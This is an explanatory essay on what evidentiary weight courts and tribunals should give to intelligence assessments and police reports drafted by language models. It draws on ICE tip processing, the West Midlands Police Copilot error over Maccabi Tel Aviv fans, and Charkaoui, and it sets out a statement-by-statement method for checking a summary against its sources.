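# Evidentiary standards for intelligence assessments generated by language models

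## What these assessments are and who has to judge them

For a court, an intelligence assessment is an official text containing a statement or inference about a person, written for security or law-enforcement purposes. It might say that a man belongs to an armed group, or that a woman will probably abscond before her hearing. Until recently officials wrote these texts themselves from source documents such as tips, interview notes, intercepts and police records, and an advocate who doubted a sentence could ask who wrote it and how the writer knew. Some agencies now leave part of the writing to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Judges, tribunal members and inspectors then have to decide how much weight to give the result, using rules of evidence developed for human authors.

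### Agencies that already use them

The most conspicuous case comes from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The stronger claim that no human took part in the writing comes from Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Politico called the report "fully autonomous", according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

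The difference between these versions matters to anyone who has to weigh such a document, because a report produced without human involvement leaves an advocate nobody to question. A report that a machine "generated" may still have had an analyst who chose the sources, wrote the instructions and read the draft. Neither Defense One nor Semafor reported the subject, the model or how the report was checked, so the public cannot tell whether it concerned a person. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and he said they would "help draft key judgments", the headline conclusions that officials read first.

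Uses that involve named individuals are easier to document at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people for immigration violations. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), must publish a yearly inventory of its AI systems. This requirement began with a 2020 executive order and later became law, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). A website outside the department hosts a searchable copy of the 2025 inventory, but an advocate who wants to rely on an entry should get the original from DHS, especially since the department revised its inventory in July 2026.

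One entry in that copy, DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, concerns tips that the public submits online. Since 2 May 2025, a commercial language model in a system that ICE bought from the data-analysis company Palantir has added a short summary and a recommended case category to each tip. DHS labels the summary a BLUF, for "bottom line up front". The model must pick the category from a fixed list belonging to Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm. The model has had no further training on agency data.

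Palantir also built ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which the official description presents as a more limited tool than press reports do. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* states that since 7 June 2025 language models have extracted addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants, and that deportation officers decide which of the resulting leads to act on. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE documents and an officer's sworn testimony, reports that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each one and attaches a "confidence score" to the person's current address. It also reports that the federal health department is among the sources of addresses.

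The two accounts can both be true. DHS's entry limits the language model to extracting addresses and doesn't mention a score, so other software may draw the map and calculate the score. The testimony shows that the score affects what officers do. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that an officer, identified in the Oregon court record only as JB, said ICE goes where the pins are dense and passes over a single pin with a likelihood of "like 10 percent" that the person lives there. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said the app comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) notes that the app's accuracy and precise data sources remain unpublished. DHS did not class either the tip tool or ELITE as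 "high-impact", the label that brings stricter safeguards.

Official counts give a rough idea of how widely federal agencies use AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports 238 uses at DHS in 2025, 86 of them in law enforcement. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 across 56 federal agencies, about twice the 2024 number. Only some of these uses involve language models; the DHS list also includes facial recognition and an underwater vehicle. DHS describes its inventory as one of "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, so a closed hearing may well concern a system that appears on no public list.

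### One tip, from web form to database

Suppose a woman fills in ICE's web form in Spanish. She writes that a coworker told her that Luis, who rents the flat above the bakery, *mueve gente* ("moves people"), and that there are always different men at his door. The phrase could equally describe a smuggler or a man who drives day labourers to building sites.

The model writes its bottom line in English whatever the language of the tip, so it translates and condenses in a single step. It might write, "Tipster reports that Luis is smuggling migrants from an apartment above a bakery." This turns an ambiguous verb into an allegation of a crime and omits the coworker, so second-hand talk reads like a first-hand report. An analyst who doesn't know Spanish can click a button to translate the tip's full "violation summary" field into English. This check is useful but weak, because the analyst is comparing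 two machine-written English texts and never reads the woman's own words.

The next step in many such systems is retrieval, in which a program searches the agency's databases for related records and adds what it finds to the text the model works from. DHS's entry on tips mentions no automatic search of this kind, but ELITE draws on several sources, including ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database. Retrieval can greatly improve a summary, but it can also bring in records about the wrong person. If the search returns a 2014 arrest of someone else with Luis's name and a similar date of birth, the model will work that arrest into its account as smoothly as it would a correct one. This danger is older than language models. *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists shared names and birth dates among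 the causes of mistaken identity.

The model might then flag the tip by recommending a category for human smuggling from its fixed list. DHS expects these recommendations to help the tip-line team reach urgent cases sooner. The category therefore affects which tips staff read first, before anyone has looked into what the woman meant. When an analyst opens the tip, the bottom line is already there. DHS counts this as a benefit because it saves time, but the analyst then reads the original with the word "smuggling" in mind.

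If the analyst thinks the tip is worth pursuing, some version of it goes into a case-management system. ICE's main one is Investigative Case Management, which Palantir designed and manages. McKay (2026), in *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*, reports that plaintiffs in Maine allege DHS agents used this system to compile dossiers on people who had merely observed immigration operations. McKay does not mention a language model. Once Luis's entry is in such a database, it looks like any other official record. An officer who finds it three years later, while checking an application for a visa or citizenship, sees a plain statement about smuggling. The Spanish text may still be in the system, but the officer would need a reason to look for it.

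### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it uses the instructions, the tip, any records from the search and the text written so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Tipster reports that Luis is", it might give "smuggling" 45 per cent, "transporting" 30 per cent and divide the rest among thousands of others. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Once "smuggling" is in the text, "migrants" becomes very likely and "day labourers" very unlikely. A second run on the same tip could produce "transporting day labourers" instead.

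The probabilities come from training. The program predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right token a little more probable next time. Developers then train the model further, on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions well. A good model trained this way usually summarises a short document accurately, because the words of the document strongly affect the probabilities it calculates.

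However, the basic procedure never compares the finished sentence with what happened above the bakery. The same arithmetic produces true and false sentences, and they look the same on the page. An unsupported or false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, which is slightly misleading because the model isn't malfunctioning when it produces one.

A human author's style often gives readers a clue that a claim is weak. A tipster who is guessing tends to ramble and contradict herself, and an officer who has not read the file tends to write vaguely. A model's prose is equally smooth whether its source is strong or thin, so its mistakes are hard to notice. It can write "possibly" or "unconfirmed", but it predicts those words the same way it predicts any others, and they may not match the state of the evidence. The underlying probabilities hold some information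 about how settled an answer is, but analysts rarely see them, and a high probability for a word describes the text, which may differ from the facts about Luis. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are just as smoothly written.

### Summaries and risk flags

The two things that ICE's model adds to a tip call for different tests. The bottom line is a summary, meant only to restate what the source documents say. Anyone with the tip and help from a Spanish reader can check it by looking for the passage that supports each phrase. A phrase with no such passage is unsupported, as "smuggling" would be. This test requires no statistics, but it shows only whether the summary matches the source. If the woman invented the story out of spite, the summary could pass the test and still be false.

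The recommended category is a risk flag, an assessment that sorts a person into a category, score or priority. ICE's tip-sorting tool sorts the tip, but the consequences fall on the person in it. A flag goes beyond its sources, so there is no passage to check it against. ICE's "Hurricane Score" is a clear example. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the agency used the score from February 2019 to rate people outside detention from one to five, with higher numbers for those it thought more likely to abscond, and has now retired it. FedScoop describes a predictive model and does not mention a language model. If a man scored four, every fact in his file could be correct and the score could still be worthless, because its value depends on how often people who scored four absconded compared with people who scored one.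 Checking that requires records of what happened to many people.

Real documents mix summary and inference. An address that ELITE copies from a warrant can be checked against the warrant, but the likelihood that the man still lives there is an inference. The CIA's "key judgments" are also inferences, even when they accompany pages of faithful summary. Some inferences are hard to notice because they appear within summaries, as the one about Luis did, and choosing which facts to leave out is itself a judgment. A judge therefore has to examine a mixed document sentence by sentence before choosing a test.

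### The forums and what each decides

Admissibility is whether a court may consider an item of evidence at all, and weight is how much the item counts once the court considers it. In a jury trial the judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight, while a judge sitting alone decides both. A threshold is the degree of proof that a decision requires. Reasonable suspicion, the lowest of the common thresholds, requires specific facts and rational inferences from them. Probable cause, which US police need for an arrest, requires more. The civil standard requires that a claim be more likely true than not, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same conclusion about Luis might justify a few phone calls but fall far short of justifying a verdict.

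Criminal trials have the strictest rules on what evidence may be admitted, but machine-written text is perhaps more likely to matter earlier, when an officer uses it to ask for a search warrant. In a civil case, a judge can order a stop to a practice long before trial. For example, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), a challenge to warrantless immigration arrests, began on 30 October 2025, the day ICE detained the woman who brought it in Woodburn, Oregon. Officers had gone to the area after the software ELITE flagged it, according to IBTimes UK, which adds that a separate face-recognition app then returned two different names for her. *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon* (Rush, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered agents in the state to stop arresting people without warrants unless those people were likely to escape.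 The legal question was about the arrests, and the software came up in explaining how officers chose the place. Many machine-written texts will probably reach judges this way, as background to a dispute about something else.

Court review of an agency decision is narrower. The judge asks whether the agency acted lawfully and had adequate grounds, usually on the agency's own file, and does not decide the facts afresh. In this review, the court may defer to the agency, which means accepting its judgment unless it is clearly unreasonable. Deference rests on the idea that experienced officials applied their expertise to the material. It is unsettled how much deference a paragraph deserves when a model drafted it and an official approved it in a few seconds.

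Some tribunals hear closed material, which is evidence that the judge sees and the person concerned does not. One is the United Kingdom's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears appeals against deportation on national-security grounds. A security-cleared lawyer, the special advocate, argues for the person in the closed sessions but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with them. These tribunals admit almost anything, including hearsay, so nearly everything depends on how much weight they give the evidence. They also lose a check that open courts rely on, because the person cannot correct evidence they have not seen. Luis would have to see the sentence before he could explain that he drives labourers to work.

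A watchdog is a body outside the line of command that inspects an agency. It seldom decides individual cases, but it can read hundreds of files and look for a pattern, which no court can easily do. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies after its watchlist inquiry. DHS's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had at first left 66 AI uses off its mandatory inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov.

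### The terrorist watchlist

The terrorist watchlist, formally the Terrorist Screening Dataset, is the largest US system for recording official suspicion of individuals. The government created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to merge the lists that different agencies kept. It held over one million names in 2024, according to a civil-liberties oversight board cited in the D.C. Circuit's *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026). Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies and some foreign allies nominate people, and the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, accepts or rejects each nomination. GAO does not mention language models in its account of this process. The list is relevant here because a nomination has to rest on written claims about a person, a kind of text that agencies have begun to produce by machine.

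People can be listed if there is reasonable suspicion that they are engaging in terrorism, have done so or intend to, or are preparing for or aiding it. People on the No Fly List, a subset of the list, must also meet at least one of four further criteria, and they cannot board flights to, from or over the United States. Those on another subset, the Selectee List, face extra screening at airports. A third subset, called Watchlist Exceptions, holds people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. Federal agencies consult the list for passports, visas, security clearances and firearms checks, and police officers who stop a listed driver are advised to approach with caution. The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is on the list. The main exception is a limited redress procedure, mainly for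 travellers.

Khalid, a US citizen, found out through that procedure after he could not board a flight from Pakistan in 2019. The official reason was that he represented "a threat of engaging in or conducting a violent act of terrorism" and had the operational capability to do so. This is one of the No Fly criteria almost word for word, and it flags a risk without including anything a reader could check against a source.

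Khalid's case also shows how the choice of forum can settle a dispute before anyone looks at the evidence. The No Fly List and the wider watchlist have different legal custodians, so his claims were split between two courts. The appeals court had exclusive power over the No Fly claims, and a district court heard the claims about the wider watchlist. In April 2026 the appeals court held, over Judge Pillard's dissent, that he could not contest the wider listing in the district court while the No Fly order stood, because a win there would in effect undo an order over which only the appeals court has power. On the same day it dismissed part of his No Fly petition and denied the rest.

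## Find out how the assessment was made

A reviewer who doubts the sentence about Luis needs a provenance record, the saved material that shows where the sentence came from. It should include the source documents, the instructions to the model, the model's name and version, any passages retrieved by search, every draft, all human edits and the name of the person who signed the assessment. The software handles nearly all of this material while producing the text, so keeping it costs an agency little beyond storage.

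### What each item lets a reviewer test

A tribunal can learn most of what it needs from the source documents. If it has the woman's Spanish message, it can see that she wrote *mueve gente* and was passing on what a coworker had told her. An English translation can't replace the message, because the error may be in the translation.

The instructions, or prompt, usually come in two layers. The agency or its vendor writes standing instructions that apply to every tip, and an analyst may add a request about a particular one. Either layer can bias the result. "Identify the criminal violation in this tip" assumes that there is one, so a model will tend to supply it. "Summarise this tip and state whether it alleges a crime" would be fairer to Luis. A reviewer who sees only the finished sentence can't tell whether the allegation came from the tip, the model or the prompt.

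A product name is not enough to identify the model, because vendors often replace the model without changing the name. A reviewer who has the exact version and settings can look up that version's test results and rerun the same tip, perhaps fifty times. If "smuggling" appears in 48 of the runs, the model interprets the verb consistently, though perhaps wrongly. If it appears in 26, its appearance in Luis's file was close to a coin toss. Vendors retire old versions, so rerunning the tip may be impossible by the time a case reaches a hearing.

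The retrieved passages show which records the program gave the model, so a reviewer would use them to catch the 2014 arrest of the other Luis. The agency needs to save a copy of each passage as the model received it, because searching the corrected database two years later won't show what the model was given.

Drafts and edits show who introduced a word. If the machine's draft had "transporting people" and the signed version has "smuggling", counsel should ask the officer about the change. If the machine wrote "smuggling", counsel can ask why the officer left it in. The officer who signed the assessment has to answer for the wording in either case. In US federal courts, the same records would also help a party meet draft Rule 707, a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence.

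### The match that never took place

A British case shows how hard it is to reconstruct afterwards how an assessment was made. In autumn 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, considered a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, due on 6 November. On the advice of West Midlands Police, the group recommended that no Maccabi fans receive tickets. The assessment concerned a crowd and not a named person, but two bodies have since examined it closely in public. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews for the preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Members of Parliament (MPs) questioned the force twice and reviewed recordings of the group's meetings for the Home Affairs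 Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October 2025, the force said that Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place, as a quick check of West Ham's fixture list would have shown.

On 1 December the committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, how the match had got into the report. He blamed "some social media scraping" and denied that anyone had run an AI search, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. On 6 January 2026 he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He had also told the inspectors that the force used no AI tools to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an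 AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

According to the force's letter to the committee, published by UK Parliament, its writer learned of this on Friday 9 January. The letter attributes the search to the force's Intelligence Manager, who was researching when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Guildford corrected his evidence and apologised. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, but it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The committee understood that others in the force knew by 6 January.

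Copilot's use was also unauthorised. In a Commons debate on 26 February, a committee member said that the force had been considering AI at the time but had not yet approved it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A policy against a tool is therefore poor evidence that nobody used it. When an agency denies using AI, an advocate should ask who checked, and whether that person looked at the researchers' accounts and browser histories or only asked their managers.

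### The notes and the eight inaccuracies

The force's view of Maccabi fans rested heavily on disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when the club played Ajax. On 1 October 2025 a West Midlands officer discussed the disorder with Dutch commanders by video. Nobody recorded the meeting. The officer told inspectors that he took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes. Accounts of the conversation differ, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

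The force told the committee that the Dutch police never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark but explained that they had meant the disorder on both sides. No original note survives to show whether they made that clear on the day.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report of 24 October.

| What the force wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
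| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | The force's own records of the Dutch briefing gave about 2,000; Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli Defence Forces | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, not residential communities |
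| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports refer to one assault on one driver, as well as damage to vehicles |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by pro-Palestinians |
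| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Only the first of these is entirely invented. The rest distort something real, and nearly all of them make the fans look worse. The figure of 5,000 has at least two possible origins. Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford called the number a "professional assumption". The handwritten notes might have shown whether the officer misheard or somebody supplied the figure later.

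The river claim changed between documents. The committee found the phrase "people were thrown into the river" in a letter the force sent on 10 October. By 24 October, the claim was that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. Saved drafts would show who made the change and what that person was reading at the time.

The public also cannot tell which of the Amsterdam claims came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims came from a Copilot query, but it did not say which. Cooke connected only the West Ham match with Copilot and attributed the general slant to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Both explanations can be true, because officers who already thought the fans were dangerous had little reason to doubt a search result that agreed with them.

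Police intelligence units normally grade and check information before anyone relies on it, and that procedure might have caught these errors. But some of the material in the report never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence on the operation took no part in preparing it. As a result, the force did not properly validate what it sent. It also failed to remove sensitive intelligence, and someone then leaked the report to the media. An intelligence manager ran the Copilot search, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that the material was checked rather than rely on the job title of the person who supplied it.

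### What the false claims could have caused

The dates don't support the conclusion that an AI hallucination got the fans banned. The force first planned for away fans to attend, and changed its position after meeting the Dutch police and reading official Dutch reports. On 7 October 2025 it briefed the safety group orally, and Cooke was satisfied that the main briefing was not materially inaccurate. Two days later the group's chair wrote that the preference for no away fans had met "challenge", and asked for a clearer rationale.

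The force's gold commander, the officer in overall charge of the operation, replied by letter on 10 October. The letter contained the river claim, and the Home Affairs Committee found that some of its information about Amsterdam came from an AI search. On 16 October the group heard a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors, and confirmed its advice to cut the away allocation to zero. The group was first told about the West Ham match in the written report for 24 October, eight days after it confirmed that advice.

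The invented match therefore cannot have caused the original ban. The AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam could have contributed, because the chair had them six days before the decision, in a letter meant to answer doubts. Cooke adds that the inaccuracies must have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. But the force preferred a ban before it sent the letter, and it had other reasons for concern, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called on others to "arm themselves". Nobody has shown that the group would have decided differently without the AI material.

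On 24 October, however, the group met to take "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" using the written report, after ministers had criticised the ban. The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The group kept the ban, so the false match was part of the material for that decision, although a past fixture in London can hardly have counted for much beside the claims of violence.

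Official statements have obscured this sequence. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans, but that is accurate only for the second decision. A court deciding whether a machine's error affected an outcome should first put every version of the text in date order, then find out which version the decision-maker had.

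The IOPC is still investigating. On 26 August 2026, after examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, it announced that it had notified five people it was investigating their conduct. It sees an indication of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, who has since retired, by a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the briefing, and by a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two other senior officers face investigation for possible misconduct. The notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

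It was clearer who was responsible for the recommendation than who was responsible for the text. *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* records that when Valerie Vaz MP asked who had signed off the recommendation, the Home Secretary answered that the final decision was the chief constable's. The chief constable had backed a case whose sources he later twice described wrongly to Parliament.

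Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. According to the article, the inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence. It also calls for new guidance under which members of safety groups would declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the output. Such a declaration would have saved the MPs weeks of questions, but it would not have shown which sentences to distrust unless it included the query.

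### The duty to keep originals

Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a similar loss in *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2008). The government was trying to deport Adil Charkaoui, a permanent resident born in Morocco, under a security certificate, a document in which two ministers declare that a non-citizen is a danger to national security. A judge then decides whether the declaration is reasonable, partly on secret evidence. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service had interviewed Charkaoui in early 2002. When he asked for the notes and any recordings, the government had only summaries. The service's internal policy was to destroy officers' operational notes once they had written their reports.

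The service defended the policy by arguing that the law that created the service, which lets it collect information only "to the extent that it is strictly necessary", limited what it could keep. The Court read the phrase as a limit on collection and held that the service must retain what it properly gathers when investigating a particular person. The service must then give the ministers and the judge everything it holds on the person named in the certificate. The judge filters out what would endanger national security and passes the rest to that person.

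The Court regarded original notes as a better source of information and evidence than the summaries officers made from them, because a summary contains its author's choices about what mattered, and nobody can review those choices without the original. If the notes are gone, the ministers sign based on a text they cannot test, and the judge who reviews their decision cannot test it either.

This reasoning applies more strongly to a model's summary. An intelligence officer who has destroyed the notes can still testify in a closed hearing about what he remembers of the interview, however imperfectly. A model retains no record of the run in which it condensed Luis's tip. If someone later asks it why it wrote "smuggling", it will generate a plausible new answer, which is not evidence of what happened the first time.

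Privacy is a serious argument against a duty to keep everything, because a security service would hold raw and often mistaken material for years about people who have done nothing wrong. Destroying notes can protect their privacy, but the service in Charkaoui's case kept its conclusions and destroyed only the records needed to check them, which did little to protect him. An agency can address much of the privacy concern by restricting who may open the originals and by deleting a summary and its source together when neither is needed.

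The Court refused Charkaoui's request to end the proceedings, finding it premature, but confirmed that he was entitled to disclosure from the complete file after the judge had filtered it. In *Canada v. Harkat* (2014), the same court considered summaries of intercepted conversations whose recordings the service had destroyed under the same policy. It accepted that the destruction breached the duty but let the summaries stay in evidence, because the loss had not seriously prejudiced Mohamed Harkat's ability to answer the case. Under Canadian law, destroying originals is therefore a wrong, but the consequences depend on how much harm it did.

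### Police reports that software drafts

The same question now comes up every day in ordinary policing. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, introduced Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report narrative. The officer has to fill in gaps in the draft, then edits and approves the text and moves it into the department's own records.

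The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not save the model's original draft. An Axon product manager had told a police audience that this was "by design", because the company did not want to cause "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. The camera recording, the final report and log entries showing that an officer used the tool all survive. A defence lawyer can therefore check the report against the audio, which is the most important test, but can't separate the officer's words from the model's. If the report states that a driver "lunged" and the recording doesn't support this, the officer can blame the software, and nobody can find out whether that is true. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that it would not accept narratives written with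 AI assistance.

Software settings and company policies change, so an advocate should ask what the department's version kept on the day of the report. In some places, the law now requires departments to keep some of these records. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the tool and any video or audio used to write the report.

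Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires less than California's law. Police agencies must have a policy on generative AI, and a report made with it must carry a disclaimer saying so. The report's author must also certify that they have checked it for accuracy. The law doesn't require agencies to keep the AI draft, so a lawyer in Utah may not be able to compare it with the final report, which a lawyer in California could do.

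Even the California law leaves gaps. The minimum audit trail it requires does not include the instructions to the model. A state law of this kind governs the state's own police agencies, so it would not help Luis with a summary that ICE made. The law also may not have captured a query like the one in the West Midlands, where a member of staff looked up a fact and someone later put the answer into a document written by people.

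A federal case in Chicago shows how informal this use can be. Journalists and protesters sued over immigration agents' use of force during an enforcement campaign. In a November 2025 opinion, Judge Sara Ellis described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. She knew about this only because the agent's camera was running. In a footnote, she wrote that such use "further undermines their credibility" and might explain why the agents' reports did not match the footage. The footnote is not a precedent on AI evidence, since it was a small part of a long opinion and an appeals court had already paused the injunction that the opinion supported. Draft One at least begins with a recording of the event, but this agent gave ChatGPT so little that most of the detail in the narrative had to come from the model.

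### When the records are missing

Reviewers who ask for the provenance record will often learn that there isn't one. The legal consequences vary. In US federal civil cases, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. For lesser fault, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows only measures that cure the prejudice. In criminal cases, *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) requires a defendant to show bad faith before the loss of merely potentially useful evidence counts as a denial of due process. Although these rules make it hard to punish an agency for a missing record, a judge can still decline to believe a document that nobody can check.

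How much less weight the assessment deserves depends on which item is missing. If the drafts are lost but the Spanish tip survives, the reviewer can still compare the signed summary with its source, so the loss may hardly matter. If the tip is lost, the summary shows that a program produced the word "smuggling" and an officer left it in, but it gives little reason to think that Luis smuggled anyone. Without other evidence, a tribunal should give the allegation very little weight. If nobody can show which words the official wrote or changed, the court also has less reason to defer to the text as expert judgment. If the agency can't identify the model's version, it can't rely on accuracy figures for another version.

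The reason for the gap also matters. An agency that bought a system that never saved drafts made a poor choice, but it did not hide anything specific to Luis's case. If staff deleted the drafts after his lawyer asked for them, the natural inference is that the drafts would have hurt the agency. A missing first draft is more suspicious in California than in Utah, because the California department had a legal duty to keep it. If an agency confidently denies using AI and turns out to be wrong, as the chief constable did, a reviewer should distrust its other assurances about how it made the document.

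An assessment may still be true when the record of how it was made is missing. The West Midlands officer threw away his notes, but there had been serious disorder in Amsterdam, and Maccabi fans caused some of it. The reviewer should check the claim against a source the agency did not write, as the inspectors did when they went back to the Dutch police and the official Dutch reports. For Luis, that might mean asking the coworker what she saw, or finding the builders who hired the men he drove.

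## Check each statement against its source

If the source documents survive, a reviewer can check each statement in the assessment against them. The work is slow, but it needs no technical knowledge. Cooke's inspectors did much the same when they found eight inaccuracies in the West Midlands report.

### The procedure

Before reading the assessment, the reviewer should read the source and list what it contains. Someone who starts with the assessment will read the source with the assessment's wording in mind, as the analyst did with "smuggling".

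The next step is to split the assessment into factual statements that could each be true or false on their own. "Luis, who owns a white van, met two men on 3 March" contains three: he owns a white van, he met two men, and the meeting was on 3 March. An attribution such as "Tipster reports that" is also a factual statement, because it identifies who supplied the information, and it can be wrong even if the rest of the sentence is right.

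The reviewer then finds the passage behind each statement and copies it out next to the statement. Copying is tedious, but it stops reviewers from accepting a statement because they vaguely remember something like it in the file. Four marks are enough to record the result. A statement is supported if the passage backs all of it with the same degree of certainty. It is partly supported if the passage backs only some of it or is less certain. It is unsupported if nothing in the sources backs it, though it may still be true. It is contradicted if the sources contain the opposite. If a statement has no passage, the saved drafts may show that the officer added it from personal knowledge, and counsel can then ask for its basis.

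Finally, the reviewer checks the list from the first reading for anything important that the assessment leaves out. This step is easy to skip because there is no sentence to check when a point is missing.

People miss errors when they judge a summary all at once, although this is quicker than checking each statement. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries, in which people had judged each summary as a whole to be faithful or unfaithful to its source. Five language models then scored every sentence separately. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In two of the collections, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence scores more closely than this strict rule, whichever model did the scoring. The evidence from the other two was mixed. People often seem to pass a summary because most of it is right.

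Because models produced those sentence scores, the researchers checked some by hand. They reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The same pattern appeared within single sentences, which is a good reason to split long ones.

Reviewers could check an assessment faster if the agency marked which sentences a machine wrote, because they would know where to start. In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (June 2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University recommends marking these sentences and describing the prompts. Reviewers would still need to check the sentences that officers wrote.

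### The procedure applied to Luis

Suppose an officer phones the woman who reported Luis and types up this note:

> Caller's coworker Marta told her on 3 March that Luis "moves people". Marta says he does not charge them. Different men come to the flat at about 5 a.m. with tools and are back by evening. Caller thinks Luis may own a white van. Police arrested his cousin Rafael, who also stays at the flat, in 2019. Caller and Luis have argued about parking.

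A model then summarises the note for the file:

> Caller reports that Luis has been smuggling people since 3 March. He charges them and owns a white van. Police arrested him in 2019. Different men come to his flat at about 5 a.m.

The summary is shorter and easier to read than the note, and nothing in it looks odd. A reviewer who splits it into statements gets this result.

| Statement in the summary | What the note contains | Mark |
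|---|---|---|
| Luis smuggles people | Marta told the caller that he "moves people" | Partly supported |
| He has done so since 3 March | 3 March is the date of Marta's remark | Unsupported |
| He charges them | Marta says he does not charge them | Contradicted |
| He owns a white van | The caller thinks he may own one | Partly supported |
| Police arrested him in 2019 | Police arrested his cousin Rafael | Unsupported |
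| Different men come to the flat at about 5 a.m. | The same | Supported |

Only one of the six statements matches its source. A current model would rarely make so many mistakes in such a short text, but the example combines them to show what each looks like.

The reviewer then checks the list from the first reading and finds two omissions. The men carry tools and come back by evening, which fits building work much better than smuggling. The caller has also quarrelled with Luis, which gives her a possible motive for accusing him. Without mention of the tools, even the supported statement that strangers arrive at five in the morning is misleading, because it sounds sinister in a paragraph about smuggling. Few officers would open an investigation if the summary accurately stated that men with tools leave early and return by evening, and that a coworker told the caller Luis moves people without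 charging them.

### The errors that matter most about a person

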